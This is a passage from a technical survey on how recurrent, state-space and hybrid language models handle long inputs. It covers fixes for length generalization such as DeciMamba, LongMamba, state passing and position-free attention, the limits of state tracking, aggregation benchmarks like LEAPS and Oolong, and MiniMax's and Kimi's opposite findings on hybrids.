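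After fine-tuning on passkey retrieval at 2,000 tokens, the small Mamba could find a five-digit code in up to 16,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, or up to 128,000 with DeciMamba. In a harder task, the model was trained to pick out the document that matched a query from sets of 11 documents. When tested with 60 documents, DeciMamba raised accuracy from 45.3% to 65.3%, and with 100 documents, from 5.7% to 37.0%. With 160 documents, or about 32,000 tokens, it reached only 5.3%. On LongBench questions about single documents in several fields, a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba with DeciMamba scored 26.1 on texts under 4,000 words, 13.7 on texts of 4,000 to 8,000, and 4.6 on longer ones. Scores without DeciMamba were lower and fell with text length in the same way.

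*LongMamba* (Ye, Xia and colleagues, 2025) refined the idea by treating the state's channels differently. Most channels in a Mamba state respond only to nearby text, while a minority reach back across the whole training length. LongMamba does not change the local channels. In the global ones, it skips every token whose step size falls below a threshold, so the state neither fades nor changes at that token. The threshold rises with input length to keep total fading about the same as at the training length.

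On books, the perplexity of three unmodified models passed 40 soon after 10,000 tokens, while LongMamba kept all three below 20 up to 60,000. Despite its low perplexity, one of these models, Zamba2-1.2B, a hybrid with a training length of 4,000 tokens, still did poorly on some tasks at 32,000 tokens. LongMamba raised its score on finding one number in essays from zero to 73%, but it scored 0.8% when it had to return all of several values for one key, and 2% to 4% on questions about paragraphs.

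A method from a group with the same first author separates the tasks even more clearly. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LAMB*, choose the tokens to keep by how strongly the last 32 tokens of the prompt draw on them. They tested Mamba2-1.3B at 16,000 tokens:

| RULER task | Unmodified | LongMamba | LAMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| One needle in repeated filler | 0 | 100 | 99 |
| One needle in essays | 0 | 2 | 90 |
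| Several values for one key | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6.5 |
| Several keys to look up | 0 | 0.8 | 24.5 |
| Variable tracking | 0 | 1.4 | 14.6 |
| Most common words | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Average of all 13 tasks | 0.3 | 10.8 | 34.0 |

LongMamba scores perfectly on the first task and 2% on the second, which repeats Huang's finding about filler text. LAMB does much better in essays, partly because it chooses what to store after reading the last 32 tokens of the prompt, which usually contain the question. It can do this only because the system keeps the whole prompt until then, which a model reading a live stream of text could not do.

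Length explains only part of the low scores in the rest of the table. Huang's Mamba-2 had twice as many parameters and averaged only 32.9% at its training length, so a 1.3-billion-parameter model might not score much above 34% even on short inputs. On HELMET, whose tasks are more realistic, LAMB more than tripled the average at 16,000 tokens, from 3.1 to 10.3, but that is still too low for the model to be useful for this kind of work.

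### Forgetting that the model never learned

Fading can't explain why Mamba-2 missed a needle placed right before the question, because the needle had no time to fade. In *Stuffed Mamba*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose instead that the model forgets too little. They found that Mamba-2 models with 370 and 780 million parameters recalled passkeys almost perfectly in contexts of up to 8,000 tokens but poorly or not at all beyond 16,000, even when the passkey was recent. Older material evidently interfered with recall of newer material.

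Fading limits the interference between overlapping keys described earlier by weakening old entries, but only if the model learns to fade them. Chen and colleagues looked at eight heads in one layer of the 370-million-parameter model and found that three still held the first token at more than 99.7% of its original strength after 8,000 tokens.

If that is the cause, making the model forget more should help, and it did in two experiments. One multiplied each fading factor by 0.9999 and wrote new tokens at 75% of their usual strength. The 0.9999 factor compounds with each token, so it cuts a token's strength to 45% of what it would otherwise be after 8,000 tokens, and to 4% after 32,000. The other experiment removed old text exactly. A Mamba-2 state is a weighted sum of everything the model has read, so subtracting a suitably faded copy of the state from r tokens ago leaves only the contribution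 of the last r tokens. Both methods reduced prediction error on long inputs without any retraining, but the first increased it on short ones.

Chen and colleagues attribute the model's failure to learn to forget to a state that is too large for the training length. If everything in a training sequence fits in the state without much interference, the model gains nothing by learning to forget. They trained a model from scratch on sequences of 512 tokens and tested it during training. Early on, it could recall recent passkeys in texts longer than 512 tokens. As training continued, recall improved within 512 tokens but got worse on longer texts, a pattern similar to overfitting.

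This predicts that a larger state needs longer training sequences. To test it, they trained models of several sizes at lengths of up to 256,000 tokens, and counted a model as having learned to forget if its error on million-token prompts never exceeded twice its highest error within the training length. For a state of N million numbers, the minimum training length, in thousands of tokens, was close to

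T_forget = 5.17 N − 4.5

The 370-million-parameter model has a state of about 12.6 million numbers, so it needs training sequences of about 61,000 tokens. The linear relationship between state size and required training length fits very closely, but it rests on only a handful of model sizes. The 780-million-parameter model still failed at every training length the budget allowed.

They also measured the longest text in which each model could find a passkey with at least 95% accuracy. This length, again in thousands of tokens, grew exponentially with the state:

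T_recall = 4.76 (1.365^N − 1) − 0.7

For the 370-million-parameter model, the formula gives about 234,000 tokens, or 28,000 with half the state. After continued training on ordinary text, the model found passkeys almost perfectly at 256,000 tokens. Chen and colleagues knew of no earlier model with fewer than a billion parameters that had done so.

This is an impressive result for such a small model, but it is easy to overinterpret. The filler was repetitive, so a long text contained hardly any more information than a short one, which Chen and colleagues give as the reason for the exponential growth. The training lengths they tried also went up to 256,000 tokens, so the result may not involve any extrapolation. The result shows that a small state can preserve five digits through a very long stretch of repetitive text. A novel or a contract keeps introducing new names and facts, and earlier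 results suggest that the number of facts a state can hold grows roughly in proportion to its size, not exponentially.

Too much fading and too little can both occur in one model, in different channels. The two explanations also come partly from different models. Ben-Kish and colleagues studied the original Mamba, whose state is about an eighth the size of Mamba-2's at similar parameter counts, so training probably pushed it harder to forget. The success of token skipping doesn't settle which problem matters more, because skipping a token avoids both the fading it would cause and the clutter it would add. Huang's results for Mamba-2 in essays fit the clutter explanation better, since the model lost even the latest needle and repeated filler did little harm.

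### States that never occur in training

*Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (Buitrago Ruiz and Gu, 2025) gives a more general explanation that applies whether the state fades too much or too little. A recurrent model computes each output from the current token and the current state. Late in a long text, the tokens are much like those early on, but the state may differ from earlier states. Training sequences normally start with an empty state and end at the training length, so the model learns to work only with the states that arise in between.

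They found such a shift in a Mamba-2 model with 130 million parameters, in which the spread of the numbers in the state almost doubled between token 2,048 and token 8,192. The problem is that the states keep changing beyond the length covered in training, not that the numbers are large. A version that they repaired had larger numbers at almost every position and worked well. As in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the failure developed only after extended training. One small model generalized to longer text until it had trained on about 7.5 times as much data as a standard rule for efficient training recommends.

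Buitrago Ruiz and Gu also measured how much a prediction changes when they remove the earliest part of the text. In ordinary prose, removing text from thousands of tokens back should make little difference, but it made a large difference in the models that failed on long inputs. The distant text was disrupting these models' predictions, so a strong influence from distant text does not prove good memory.

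If unfamiliar states are the cause, the cure is to make them familiar, and this doesn't require long training sequences. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu tried four ways of starting training sequences from a state that was not empty:

- random noise, which helped a 370-million-parameter model slightly and larger ones not at all
- noise with the same average and spread as real final states, which worked up to 780 million parameters but not at 1.3 billion
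- the final state from an unrelated sequence, called state passing, which worked at every size
- the final state from the previous part of the same document, which worked about equally well

The closer the starting states were to real ones, the better the method worked, which is good evidence for the explanation. It was also very cheap. With 500 steps of state passing, about 0.1% of the original training, models with a training length of 2,048 tokens kept their perplexity stable up to 128,000. (Chen and colleagues give the training length of the same public Mamba-2 models as 8,000 tokens, so the extrapolation factor is uncertain.)

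State passing trains the model to process text normally when its state is already full of earlier material. But that material comes from an unrelated document, so it doesn't help with the next prediction. A model could therefore succeed by learning to ignore it, and after state passing, distant text did influence the predictions less than before. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu acknowledge that a model could keep its perplexity stable by using only the most recent 2,000 tokens, so they ran three further tests.

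In the first test, they fine-tuned a 780-million-parameter Mamba-2 on passkey retrieval at 2,048 tokens, starting from the matched noise, and it found every passkey at 256,000 tokens. The filler was again a few repeated sentences, and this time the model had trained on the task itself. In the second, they trained tiny models to copy strings of 50 to 100 characters and tested them on strings of 300. State passing raised the share of correct characters from 27% to 47%. In the third, BABILong, accuracy improved at lengths of up to 256,000 tokens. Copying is the most demanding of the three tasks because every part of the input matters, and even with state passing the model got more than half the characters wrong.

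### Stable text, one needle, or the whole input

Researchers have called all of these results length generalization, but they involve three different abilities. A model can keep predicting text without breaking down, find one marked item, or use evidence from all over the input. The table sorts the remedies by ability. A dash means that the main experiments did not cover that ability.

| Remedy | Prediction stays stable | Finds one needle | Uses more of the input |
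|---|---|---|---|
| DeciMamba | To about 20 times the training length | At 128,000 tokens, after training on the task | Finds the right document among 100 in 37% of cases |
| LongMamba | To 60,000 tokens | 73% at 32,000, in essays | 0.8% on several values at 32,000 |
| LAMB | – | 90% at 16,000, in essays | 6.5% on several values at 16,000 |
| Longer training sequences (Chen and colleagues) | To 1 million tokens | At 256,000, in repetitive filler | – |
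| Non-empty starting states (Buitrago Ruiz and Gu) | To 128,000 tokens | At 256,000, in repetitive filler, after training on the task | Copies 47% of characters at three times the training length |

Most of the remedies reached the first achievement, and every one reached the second in at least one setting, but none clearly reached the third. This is partly by design for the token-skipping methods, which rely on most of a long text being unimportant. That is true of a needle test but not of a list of 5,000 part prices. Ben-Kish and colleagues warn that such methods may miss critical information in harder cases.

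Buitrago Ruiz and Gu conclude that length generalization should be easy to achieve, and that researchers comparing new recurrent designs can focus on performance within the training length. Their evidence supports this for stable perplexity. But researchers who followed this advice when testing whether models use the whole input would leave out the lengths at which these models do worst.

### Position encoding in hybrids

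Hybrid models have both problems, since their recurrent layers can reach unfamiliar states and their full-attention layers can receive unfamiliar positions. Developers can remove the second problem by leaving position encoding out of the full-attention layers. The other layers still provide information about order, because the influence of earlier text on a recurrent state fades with distance and a sliding window covers only recent text.

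*Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (Liu, He and Qiu, 2026) tested this in models with 376 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 50 billion tokens in sequences of 4,000 and then on another 5 billion in sequences of 32,000. In most of the hybrids, one layer in four used full attention, and the rest used a 128-token sliding window or a recurrent design (Gated DeltaNet or gated linear attention). Leaving position encoding out of the full-attention layers improved results within and beyond the training length.

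Full attention without position encoding is not enough by itself, however. When Liu and colleagues mixed ordinary attention heads with position-free ones, the best ratio was usually three to one, and a larger share of position-free heads made extrapolation worse. Position-free heads were better at locating distant information, but many of them spread their attention widely and picked up noise. Adding random noise to the ordinary heads lowered long-context scores more than adding it to the position-free heads.

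After the first stage of training, the recurrent hybrids extrapolated less well than the sliding-window hybrids. The results for one of them, a Gated DeltaNet hybrid with 776 million parameters, show how much depends on the choice of needle test:

| Needle test | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 | 64,000 | 64,000, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number in repeated filler | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Number in essays | 99% | 2% | 0% | 90% |
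| Long identification code in essays | 62% | 5% | 0% | 53% |

Judged by the first test alone, the unmodified hybrid seems to work at 16 times its training length, but it almost completely fails the second test at four times its training length.

The last column includes two changes that need no further training. The first multiplies the full attention's match scores by the logarithm of the text length, with the training length as the base. This factor is about 1.33 at 64,000 tokens, and it sharpens attention to offset its tendency to spread out over more tokens as the text grows. The second change restricts the recurrent layers to a window of about 4,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues run each layer on overlapping stretches of text and keep only the last 1,024 outputs of each stretch, so the recurrent layers do roughly four times as much computation.

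The improvement therefore comes from restricting the recurrent layers to nearby text and leaving long-range retrieval to full attention. Beyond the training length, these hybrids performed worse when their recurrent state could cover an unlimited past.

In *Neural Attention Search Linear*, Deng, Winje and colleagues (2026) mix softmax and linear attention within a sequence instead of assigning each layer one kind. Their model divides the text into blocks of 64 tokens. For each block, each head learns whether to keep the individual tokens for softmax attention or compress them into a Gated DeltaNet state. They trained models with about 800 million parameters on sequences of 4,096 tokens and tested them on RULER's retrieval tasks.

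| Model | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 25% | 14% | 4% |
| Hybrid with fixed full-attention layers | 47% | 2% | 0% |
| Block-by-block choice in every layer | 39% | 13% | 5% |
| Block-by-block choice in some layers | 49% | 32% | 21% |

The fixed hybrid and the best block-by-block model have similar scores at the training length and similar perplexities on Wikipedia text, at 18.8 and 18.5. The block-by-block model does better only on longer inputs. Deng and colleagues attribute this gain to mixing the two kinds of attention within a sequence. However, the best model had no position encoding in its softmax attention, while the version that used block-by-block choice in every layer had rotary encoding and declined much faster. Given what Liu and colleagues found, the missing position encoding may account for much of the gain.

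### Longer sequences or better long data

The obvious alternative to these repairs is to train on longer sequences, but that takes more memory, even for a recurrent model. When Ben-Kish and colleagues trained a Mamba with only 130 million parameters, sequences of more than 30,000 tokens did not fit on a 48 GB GPU. Using more memory is worthwhile only if the model lacks long training sequences, rather than texts or training objectives that reward the use of distant information.

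Training on longer sequences improves stability. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu found that models trained from scratch on longer sequences held up better on long text, and that larger models needed longer sequences, which agrees with the threshold that Chen and colleagues found. But state passing gave the same stability with short sequences, so the model needs exposure to realistic states during training, and long sequences are one way to provide it.

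Training on long sequences does not necessarily teach a model to use distant information. In the second training stage of the experiments by Liu and colleagues, which used sequences of 32,000 tokens, the recurrent hybrids improved and overtook the sliding-window hybrids. The sliding-window hybrids gained little, and for some of them, sharpening attention without the extra training had worked at least as well. The extra training mostly improved their short-range prediction. Their prediction error fell sharply at early positions but only slightly at late ones, and their weights changed much more in the sliding-window layers, which could see only 128 tokens, than in the full-attention layers.

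Two changes corrected this. Widening the window to 2,048 tokens during the second stage improved scores on RULER and BABILong. Training with LongCE also improved them. This training objective, which Fang and colleagues proposed together with LongPPL, gives more weight to tokens that distant text makes easier to predict. With both changes, the sliding-window hybrids became competitive with the Gated DeltaNet hybrids. The training sequences were equally long with and without these changes, so long sequences alone had not been enough. One likely reason is that only a small share of the tokens in ordinary documents depends strongly on distant text, so a longer sequence mostly adds tokens that the model can predict from the last few sentences.

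None of these studies varies sequence length and data quality separately, so we can't tell from them how much each contributes. LongCE also changes the weight of each token, not the documents. A direct test would train four versions of the same hybrid on equal numbers of tokens, combining short or long sequences with either ordinary documents or documents chosen for their long-range dependencies. It would have to measure more than perplexity and retrieval of a needle from repeated filler, because all four versions might score about the same on those two tests.

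## Tracking changes and learning patterns over long inputs

The last step of the inference is that a model can use what it retains to answer questions. A recall test covers only the case where the answer is a fact stated in the text. Many questions about long texts have answers that don't appear anywhere, and the model has to work them out from many passages. Doing so can take any of these abilities:

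- **State tracking** means working out the current situation after a series of changes. A ball is under the first of three cups. Someone swaps cups 1 and 3, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2. The ball moves to cup 3, then to cup 2, and ends under cup 1. A model that misses the second swap will answer cup 3.
- **Aggregation** means combining many small judgments about separate parts of a text. To report how many of 2,000 customer messages are complaints, a model has to classify every message and add up the results.
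- **Pattern learning** means inferring a tendency from many examples and using it to make a prediction. A rock-paper-scissors player may tend to repeat a winning move and change a losing one. No line in the record of past games states this habit, but a model that has picked it up can predict the next move better than by guessing.

Missing one message barely changes the count of complaints, but missing one swap can make the ball's position completely wrong.

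### Why tracking seems to suit recurrent models

Recall gets harder for a fixed-size memory as the text grows because there are more facts to keep, but the memory needed for tracking stays the same. Three balls under five cups can be in at most 5³ = 125 arrangements, so storing the current one takes 7 bits, however many swaps there have been. In LEAPS, Yen and colleagues use 100 tables with five cups and three balls each, which takes less than 90 bytes to store. The 64 MiB state in the earlier examples is more than 700,000 times as large.

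A recurrent model can update its memory as it reads each swap. A full-attention model keeps the whole list of swaps, but it has only a fixed number of layers to combine them unless it writes out intermediate steps.

According to *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026), a linear recurrent model can track the order of n items with a state of n − 1 dimensions. The state stays this small only if the text states every change clearly. If the changes are uncertain, a full account of the possible orders takes n! numbers. For five items, that is 120 numbers instead of 4.

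### Why Mamba can't follow swaps

Many recurrent models still fail at tracking changes. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) proved that with a fixed number of layers, S4 and Mamba, like Transformers, cannot follow arbitrary rearrangements of five objects over sequences of every length. The proof assumes a widely held conjecture in complexity theory.

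The problem comes from the matrix A. A state space model multiplies its old state by A before adding new information. In S4, A is the same for every token. In Mamba, A depends on the token, but it is diagonal, so it only scales each number in the state separately. Scaling can shrink an entry, but it can't move its content to another entry, as a swap requires.

Diagonal matrices also have the same product in any order, but the order of swaps matters. If the ball is under cup 1, swapping cups 1 and 2 and then cups 2 and 3 moves it to cup 3, while the opposite order moves it to cup 2.

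The formal argument concerns how much of the calculation must happen in sequence. When A is fixed or diagonal, a circuit of constant depth can compute the state after n tokens without computing the states in between. The problems that such circuits can solve form a class called TC⁰. Tracking rearrangements of five objects is among the hardest problems in a larger class, NC¹, and the two classes are thought to differ, though this is unproven. The "state" in the title is an illusion in the sense that these models update it token by token but could have computed the same result almost entirely in parallel.

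Merrill and colleagues also trained small models on three problems with 60 possible states each, and counted the layers needed for more than 90% accuracy. A simple nonlinear recurrent network needed one layer at every length. On the two problems where order matters, Mamba, S4 and the Transformer all needed more layers as the sequences grew, and the Transformer needed at least as many as the other two. A constant-depth circuit can solve one of those two problems, so the proof doesn't explain why the models needed more layers for it. They may have been unable to learn a solution that exists.

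The limit applies to exact tracking in the worst case, and a small change in how the input is written can remove it. For example, the proof covers tracking a chess game when each move gives only the starting and ending squares. Standard chess notation, which also names the piece, may be easier to track.

### Update rules that can swap

The delta rule's matrix, I − βkkᵀ, is not diagonal. Normally β lies between 0, which erases nothing along the key k, and 1, which erases everything there. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems et al., 2024) studied what happens if β can go up to 2.

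In the earlier example, the notebook is in the kitchen and the umbrella is in the office. If someone swaps the two objects, the model uses the key k = (1, −1)/√2 and writes no new value.

| β | I − βkkᵀ | Notebook query returns | Umbrella query returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rows (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | half kitchen, half office | half kitchen, half office |
| 2 | rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) | office | kitchen |

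Setting β = 1 mixes the two facts together, and setting β = 2 swaps them exactly. The matrix multiplies anything stored along k by the eigenvalue 1 − β, which is −1 when β = 2, so the modification is called "negative eigenvalues".

*Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) summarizes two results that Grazzi and colleagues proved. Linear recurrent models with only positive eigenvalues can't determine whether someone has flipped a light switch an odd or even number of times, but products of delta-rule matrices can handle any tracking task with a fixed, finite number of states.

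*DeltaProduct* (2025) builds such products by taking several delta-rule steps for each token. Each step can swap one pair of items, so moving three items around in a circle takes two steps. The extra steps require more computation.

*Mamba-3* (2026) multiplies its state by complex numbers, which can rotate a stored value as well as shrink it. Rotating by half a turn per flip is enough to track a light switch, and a third of a turn per item is enough to keep a count modulo 3. But these rotations also give the same result in any order, so they aren't enough by themselves to track swaps, where order matters.

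Large models have adopted these changes unevenly. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a hybrid model with 7 billion parameters that uses negative eigenvalues, and points out that Kimi Linear and Qwen3.5 do not, although their recurrent layers are otherwise similar.

### What models learn to track

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) separates four kinds of change, from easiest to hardest: setting a variable once (x = 4), replacing its value (x = 4, later x = 2), changing it by some amount (x = x + 5), and swapping two variables. The researchers trained models with 275 million parameters directly on sequences of 8 to 256 changes, then tested them on sequences of up to 64,000.

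Gated DeltaNet tracked the three easier kinds of change perfectly up to 64,000 changes. The Transformers learned to track set and replaced values within the training lengths, but one version failed immediately beyond them, and the better version began to fail at about ten times those lengths. On swaps, the Transformers did not fully learn even the training lengths. Gated DeltaNet learned those lengths with or without negative eigenvalues. Beyond them, the version without negative eigenvalues failed immediately, while the version with them kept working up to about ten times the training length. Hybrids behaved much like their recurrent layers.

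The standard version tracked repeated additions that wrap around, like the hours on a clock, although the theory seems to rule this out. The proof by Grazzi and colleagues assumes exact multiplication, but real hardware rounds, and the 2026 paper shows that rounding can produce this cyclic behavior.

The advantage largely disappeared in models trained on ordinary text. Olmo 3, a Transformer with 7 billion parameters, and Olmo Hybrid both reached only about 90% on replaced values. Both were at chance on swaps at every length, even though Olmo Hybrid has negative eigenvalues. Evidently, a model needs both an update rule that permits tracking and training that teaches it to track. The models also did much better on problems written in RULER's format than on the same problems written as spreadsheet edits.

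The commercial models GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash also struggled with long inputs. They did well when values were set or replaced, but fell to chance on additions and swaps as inputs reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens.

Because these puzzles may seem far from real use, the researchers also examined short Python programs from a code-reading benchmark. They counted the steps at which changing a variable could affect the final output. Nearly every step mattered in many of the programs, as in the two harder kinds of tracking, but hardly any did in many others.

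### Strong at one, weak at the other

A small Gated DeltaNet can track 64,000 changes to a variable, but the 8-billion-parameter version in Allen-Zhu's test often failed to recall one of five birth years after 2,000 tokens of other text. Transformers have excellent recall at that distance but track changes poorly. Recall and tracking therefore have to be measured separately.

Some questions require a model to both track changes and look up facts. Suppose a warehouse log records parts moving between shelves, and a catalog lists the price of every part. To answer "What does the part now on shelf 7 cost?", a model has to track which part is on the shelf and then look up its price. Merrill and colleagues proved that hybrids can solve some formal problems, related to running code, that neither Transformers nor Gated DeltaNet can solve alone. *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence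 Models* (2026) gives another example, in which a recurrent layer computes what to look for and attention layers then find it.

Trained hybrids seem to divide the work similarly. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) tested hybrids by letting them read a context, then keeping either the KV cache or the recurrent state and resetting the other before the model processed the question. The paper concluded that the recurrent state does not work as a memory in which the model can look things up.

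### Tracking and pattern learning in LEAPS

LEAPS has six datasets for tracking and six for pattern learning. Yen and colleagues tested 30 models on it with inputs of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, and the commercial ones with up to 512,000. Besides the cups, the tracking tasks include piles of coins that grow, shrink and trade places, a market with buy and sell orders, and real code after a series of edits. The pattern tasks include predicting a chess player's next move from earlier games, and ranking research papers from their reviews as a simulated conference official with hidden preferences would.

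Despite their near-perfect recall at 512,000 tokens, the commercial models often did no better than a naive baseline on the cups, coins and market tasks, and sometimes did worse. Random guessing, the baseline for the cups, is right about 20% of the time, and the average score across all models was 26% at lengths of up to 128,000 tokens. The baseline for the coins is to repeat the starting amounts.

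Scores on LEAPS fell by up to 80% between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, while recall changed much less. Patterns should be easier to learn from longer inputs because they contain more examples, and some models did improve at moderate lengths before declining.

The cups result is more surprising than it looks because the question concerns only one of the 100 tables, so about 99% of the swaps are irrelevant. A model with good recall could pick out the swaps on that table, probably around 100 at most in a 128,000-token input, and follow only those.

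Raising the share of swaps in the coins task from 10% to 90% cut scores by as much as half on short inputs, so the models find adding and subtracting easier than rearranging. Listing the market orders in reverse mostly changed scores by less than three points, even for Kimi Linear. A model that updated its picture of the market after each order should do worse on the reversed list, so the models probably weren't working that way. However, the scores could also be similar because they were low in both directions.

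The appendix allows a rough comparison of hybrids with full-attention models. The scores below are in standard deviations above or below the average of all models and lengths. The open models are base versions without instruction training, except for Qwen3-30B.

| Model | Tracking, 8,000 tokens | Tracking, 128,000 | Patterns, 8,000 | Patterns, 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive baseline | −0.16 | −0.40 | 0.13 | −0.04 |
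| GPT-5.6 Sol (design undisclosed) | 2.07 | 1.28 | 1.59 | 1.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (full attention) | 0.45 | −0.46 | 0.52 | −0.12 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct (full attention) | 0.29 | −0.40 | 0.34 | −0.12 |
| Qwen3.5-35B (hybrid) | 0.46 | −0.20 | 0.44 | −0.01 |
| Kimi Linear (hybrid) | 0.20 | −0.41 | 0.05 | −0.37 |
| Nemotron 3 30B (hybrid) | 0.11 | −0.48 | 0.16 | −0.15 |

At 128,000 tokens, the best and worst of these open models on tracking are both hybrids, and only Qwen3.5 is clearly above the baseline. The models differ in size, age and training data, so the table can't isolate the effect of architecture. It also doesn't test the improved update rules, because Kimi Linear and Qwen3.5 don't use negative eigenvalues and Nemotron's recurrent layers are Mamba layers.

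The thinking version of Qwen3.5-35B tracked changes better than the base model on short inputs but worse on long ones. It scored 0.97 at 8,000 tokens, compared with 0.46 for the base model, and −0.93 at 128,000 tokens, compared with −0.20. The thinking models had about 16,000 extra tokens for written reasoning, and many used them up before answering. In one cups problem, a Qwen3.5 model was writing out every swap on every table and ran out of tokens at swap 817.

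Doubling the budget from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens sometimes improved scores, but raising it to 32,000 did not improve them further. At the rate of that cups attempt, 32,000 tokens would cover only about 1,600 swaps, so a much larger budget might still help a model that lists every swap. Yen and colleagues also told the models not to rely on code, so the low scores reflect what the models can work out unaided. A coding agent could solve the cups task exactly with a short program.

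### Counting across a long document

For aggregation, the main test comes from Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025), in *Oolong*. Its synthetic half joins hundreds or thousands of short texts, such as app reviews or text messages, each with a date and a user. A question might be which category is most common, or whether it became more common after a certain date. The other half uses transcripts of a Dungeons & Dragons show, with questions such as how many dice rolls an episode contained. These are scores on the synthetic half:

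| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 |

Classifying the texts was not the main difficulty. When Bertsch and colleagues put the correct label next to each text, the scores of four models rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points.

Some of the decline with length comes from the scoring. A numerical answer that is off by e earns 0.75ᵉ points, so an estimate that is 1% too high earns 0.75 if the true count is 100, but only 0.003 if it is 2,000. Some models also failed to answer some questions. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro used up its output limit on 45% of the synthetic questions, and GPT-5.2 attempted only 32%, compared with 83% for GPT-5. GPT-5.2 was more accurate than GPT-5 on the questions it attempted.

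In principle, a recurrent memory could be good at counting. Plain linear attention adds up whatever it writes, so 300 complaints can leave an entry 300 times as large as one complaint does. Fading makes this count inaccurate, because if the memory is multiplied by 0.999 at each message, the total can never exceed 1,000. The delta rule doesn't count this way either, since it replaces an entry instead of adding to it. None of the open models in Oolong's results has recurrent layers, so those results don't yet show whether trained recurrent models can count by adding up entries.

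*Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports that leading models still had room to improve on the synthetic half of Oolong in October 2026. Its system of agents, which each read at most 8,000 tokens, did worse than GPT-5.4 on short documents but matched it on those longer than 40,000 tokens. Splitting up the text works here because, as Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *LongHarness Bench*, a system can classify each message separately and then add up the results. It can therefore do well on a very long Oolong document even if none of its models reads more than a few pages at a time.

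Other questions about a whole text are harder to split into parts. In one task from Pham and colleagues, a model must find the 15 of 700 memos that conflict with the rest, and no conflict is visible in any single memo. GPT-5.6 Sol found the exact set 44% of the time when it read the memos directly. When it used a program that let it work on them through files and commands, it succeeded every time with one such program but only 10% of the time with another.

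## Large models that keep some attention

Most developers of large efficient models keep exact records of earlier tokens in at least some layers, instead of relying only on a fixed-size memory, so the model can still look up a part's price or a clause on page 3. Hybrid and sparse-attention models both do this with much less compute than full attention, and the proofs about fixed-size memory don't apply to them.

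Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Moonshot AI (the developer of the Kimi models), have published opposite conclusions about whether these models use long inputs as effectively as models with full attention do.

### Why MiniMax went back to full attention

MiniMax began with linear attention. The journalist 李 (2026) reports in *Kimi 和 DeepSeek，为什么出现在同一张模型架构图里？* that an early version with about 15 billion parameters and no full attention came close to matching a Transformer, but that larger versions had trouble retrieving exact details from long texts. The company therefore added some full attention. MiniMax-01, a 456-billion-parameter model released in January 2025, has one full-attention layer for every seven layers of Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention without the delta rule.

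Its successor M2 has full attention in all 62 layers. The model's technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), says the hybrid had seemed to match full attention on standard benchmarks, including the long-document collection LongBench, but showed clear deficits at a larger scale in complex multi-hop reasoning, which links several facts or steps. The report gives no scores for these deficits. MiniMax built proxy tests to catch such problems earlier, but doubted that the tests would predict performance at larger scales or on new kinds of task.

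According to 李, the hybrid caught up in small experiments after the team revised its tests and training. The company worried about the next deficit, which no benchmark had yet revealed. Some of its other reasons were unrelated to quality. For example, linear-attention software could not readily reuse stored work when many prompts shared the same opening.

MiniMax also tried hybrids with sliding windows for M2. It trained them on hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens, varying the share of full-attention layers, the position encoding settings and other details. Every version got worse at retrieval, multi-hop reasoning and learning from examples in the prompt. The table compares one version with full attention.

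| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| RULER, several lookups, 32,000 tokens | 99 | 99 |
| RULER, several lookups, 128,000 tokens | 99 | 93 |
| RULER, most common words, 32,000 tokens | 99 | 99 |
| RULER, most common words, 128,000 tokens | 90 | 72 |
| Translation from Kalamang | 60.0 | 45.0 |
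| Translation into Kalamang | 44.8 | 27.2 |

Kalamang is a language with fewer than 200 speakers, and the model has to learn it from a grammar book in the prompt. The two translation rows can't be compared with each other because they use different quality scores.

The hybrid and the full-attention model scored about the same on short tests and at 32,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, the hybrid lost only 6 points on lookups, which a few full-attention layers can handle, but 18 on finding the most common words, which depends on the whole input. After fine-tuning, the hybrid did worse on most agent tasks, which tend to have long contexts. It fixed 50.2% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.7% for the full-attention model. It did better on some shorter agent tasks.

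### Kimi Linear against full attention

Zhang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with Kimi Linear, whose speed an earlier section covered. It has one full-attention layer for every three layers of Kimi Delta Attention, and its full-attention layers have no position encoding. The researchers trained it and a full-attention model of the same size (48 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for any one token) on the same 1.4 trillion tokens with the same recipe. They did the same with two other hybrids. One had ordinary Gated DeltaNet as its recurrent layer, and the other was Kimi Linear with rotary position encoding in its full-attention layers. These are the scores at 128,000 tokens:

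| Test | Full attention | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | Kimi Linear with position encoding | Kimi Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER | 81.3 | 80.5 | 78.8 | 84.3 |
| MRCR | 22.6 | 23.9 | 22.0 | 29.6 |
| Learning from many examples (HELMET) | 88.0 | 85.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
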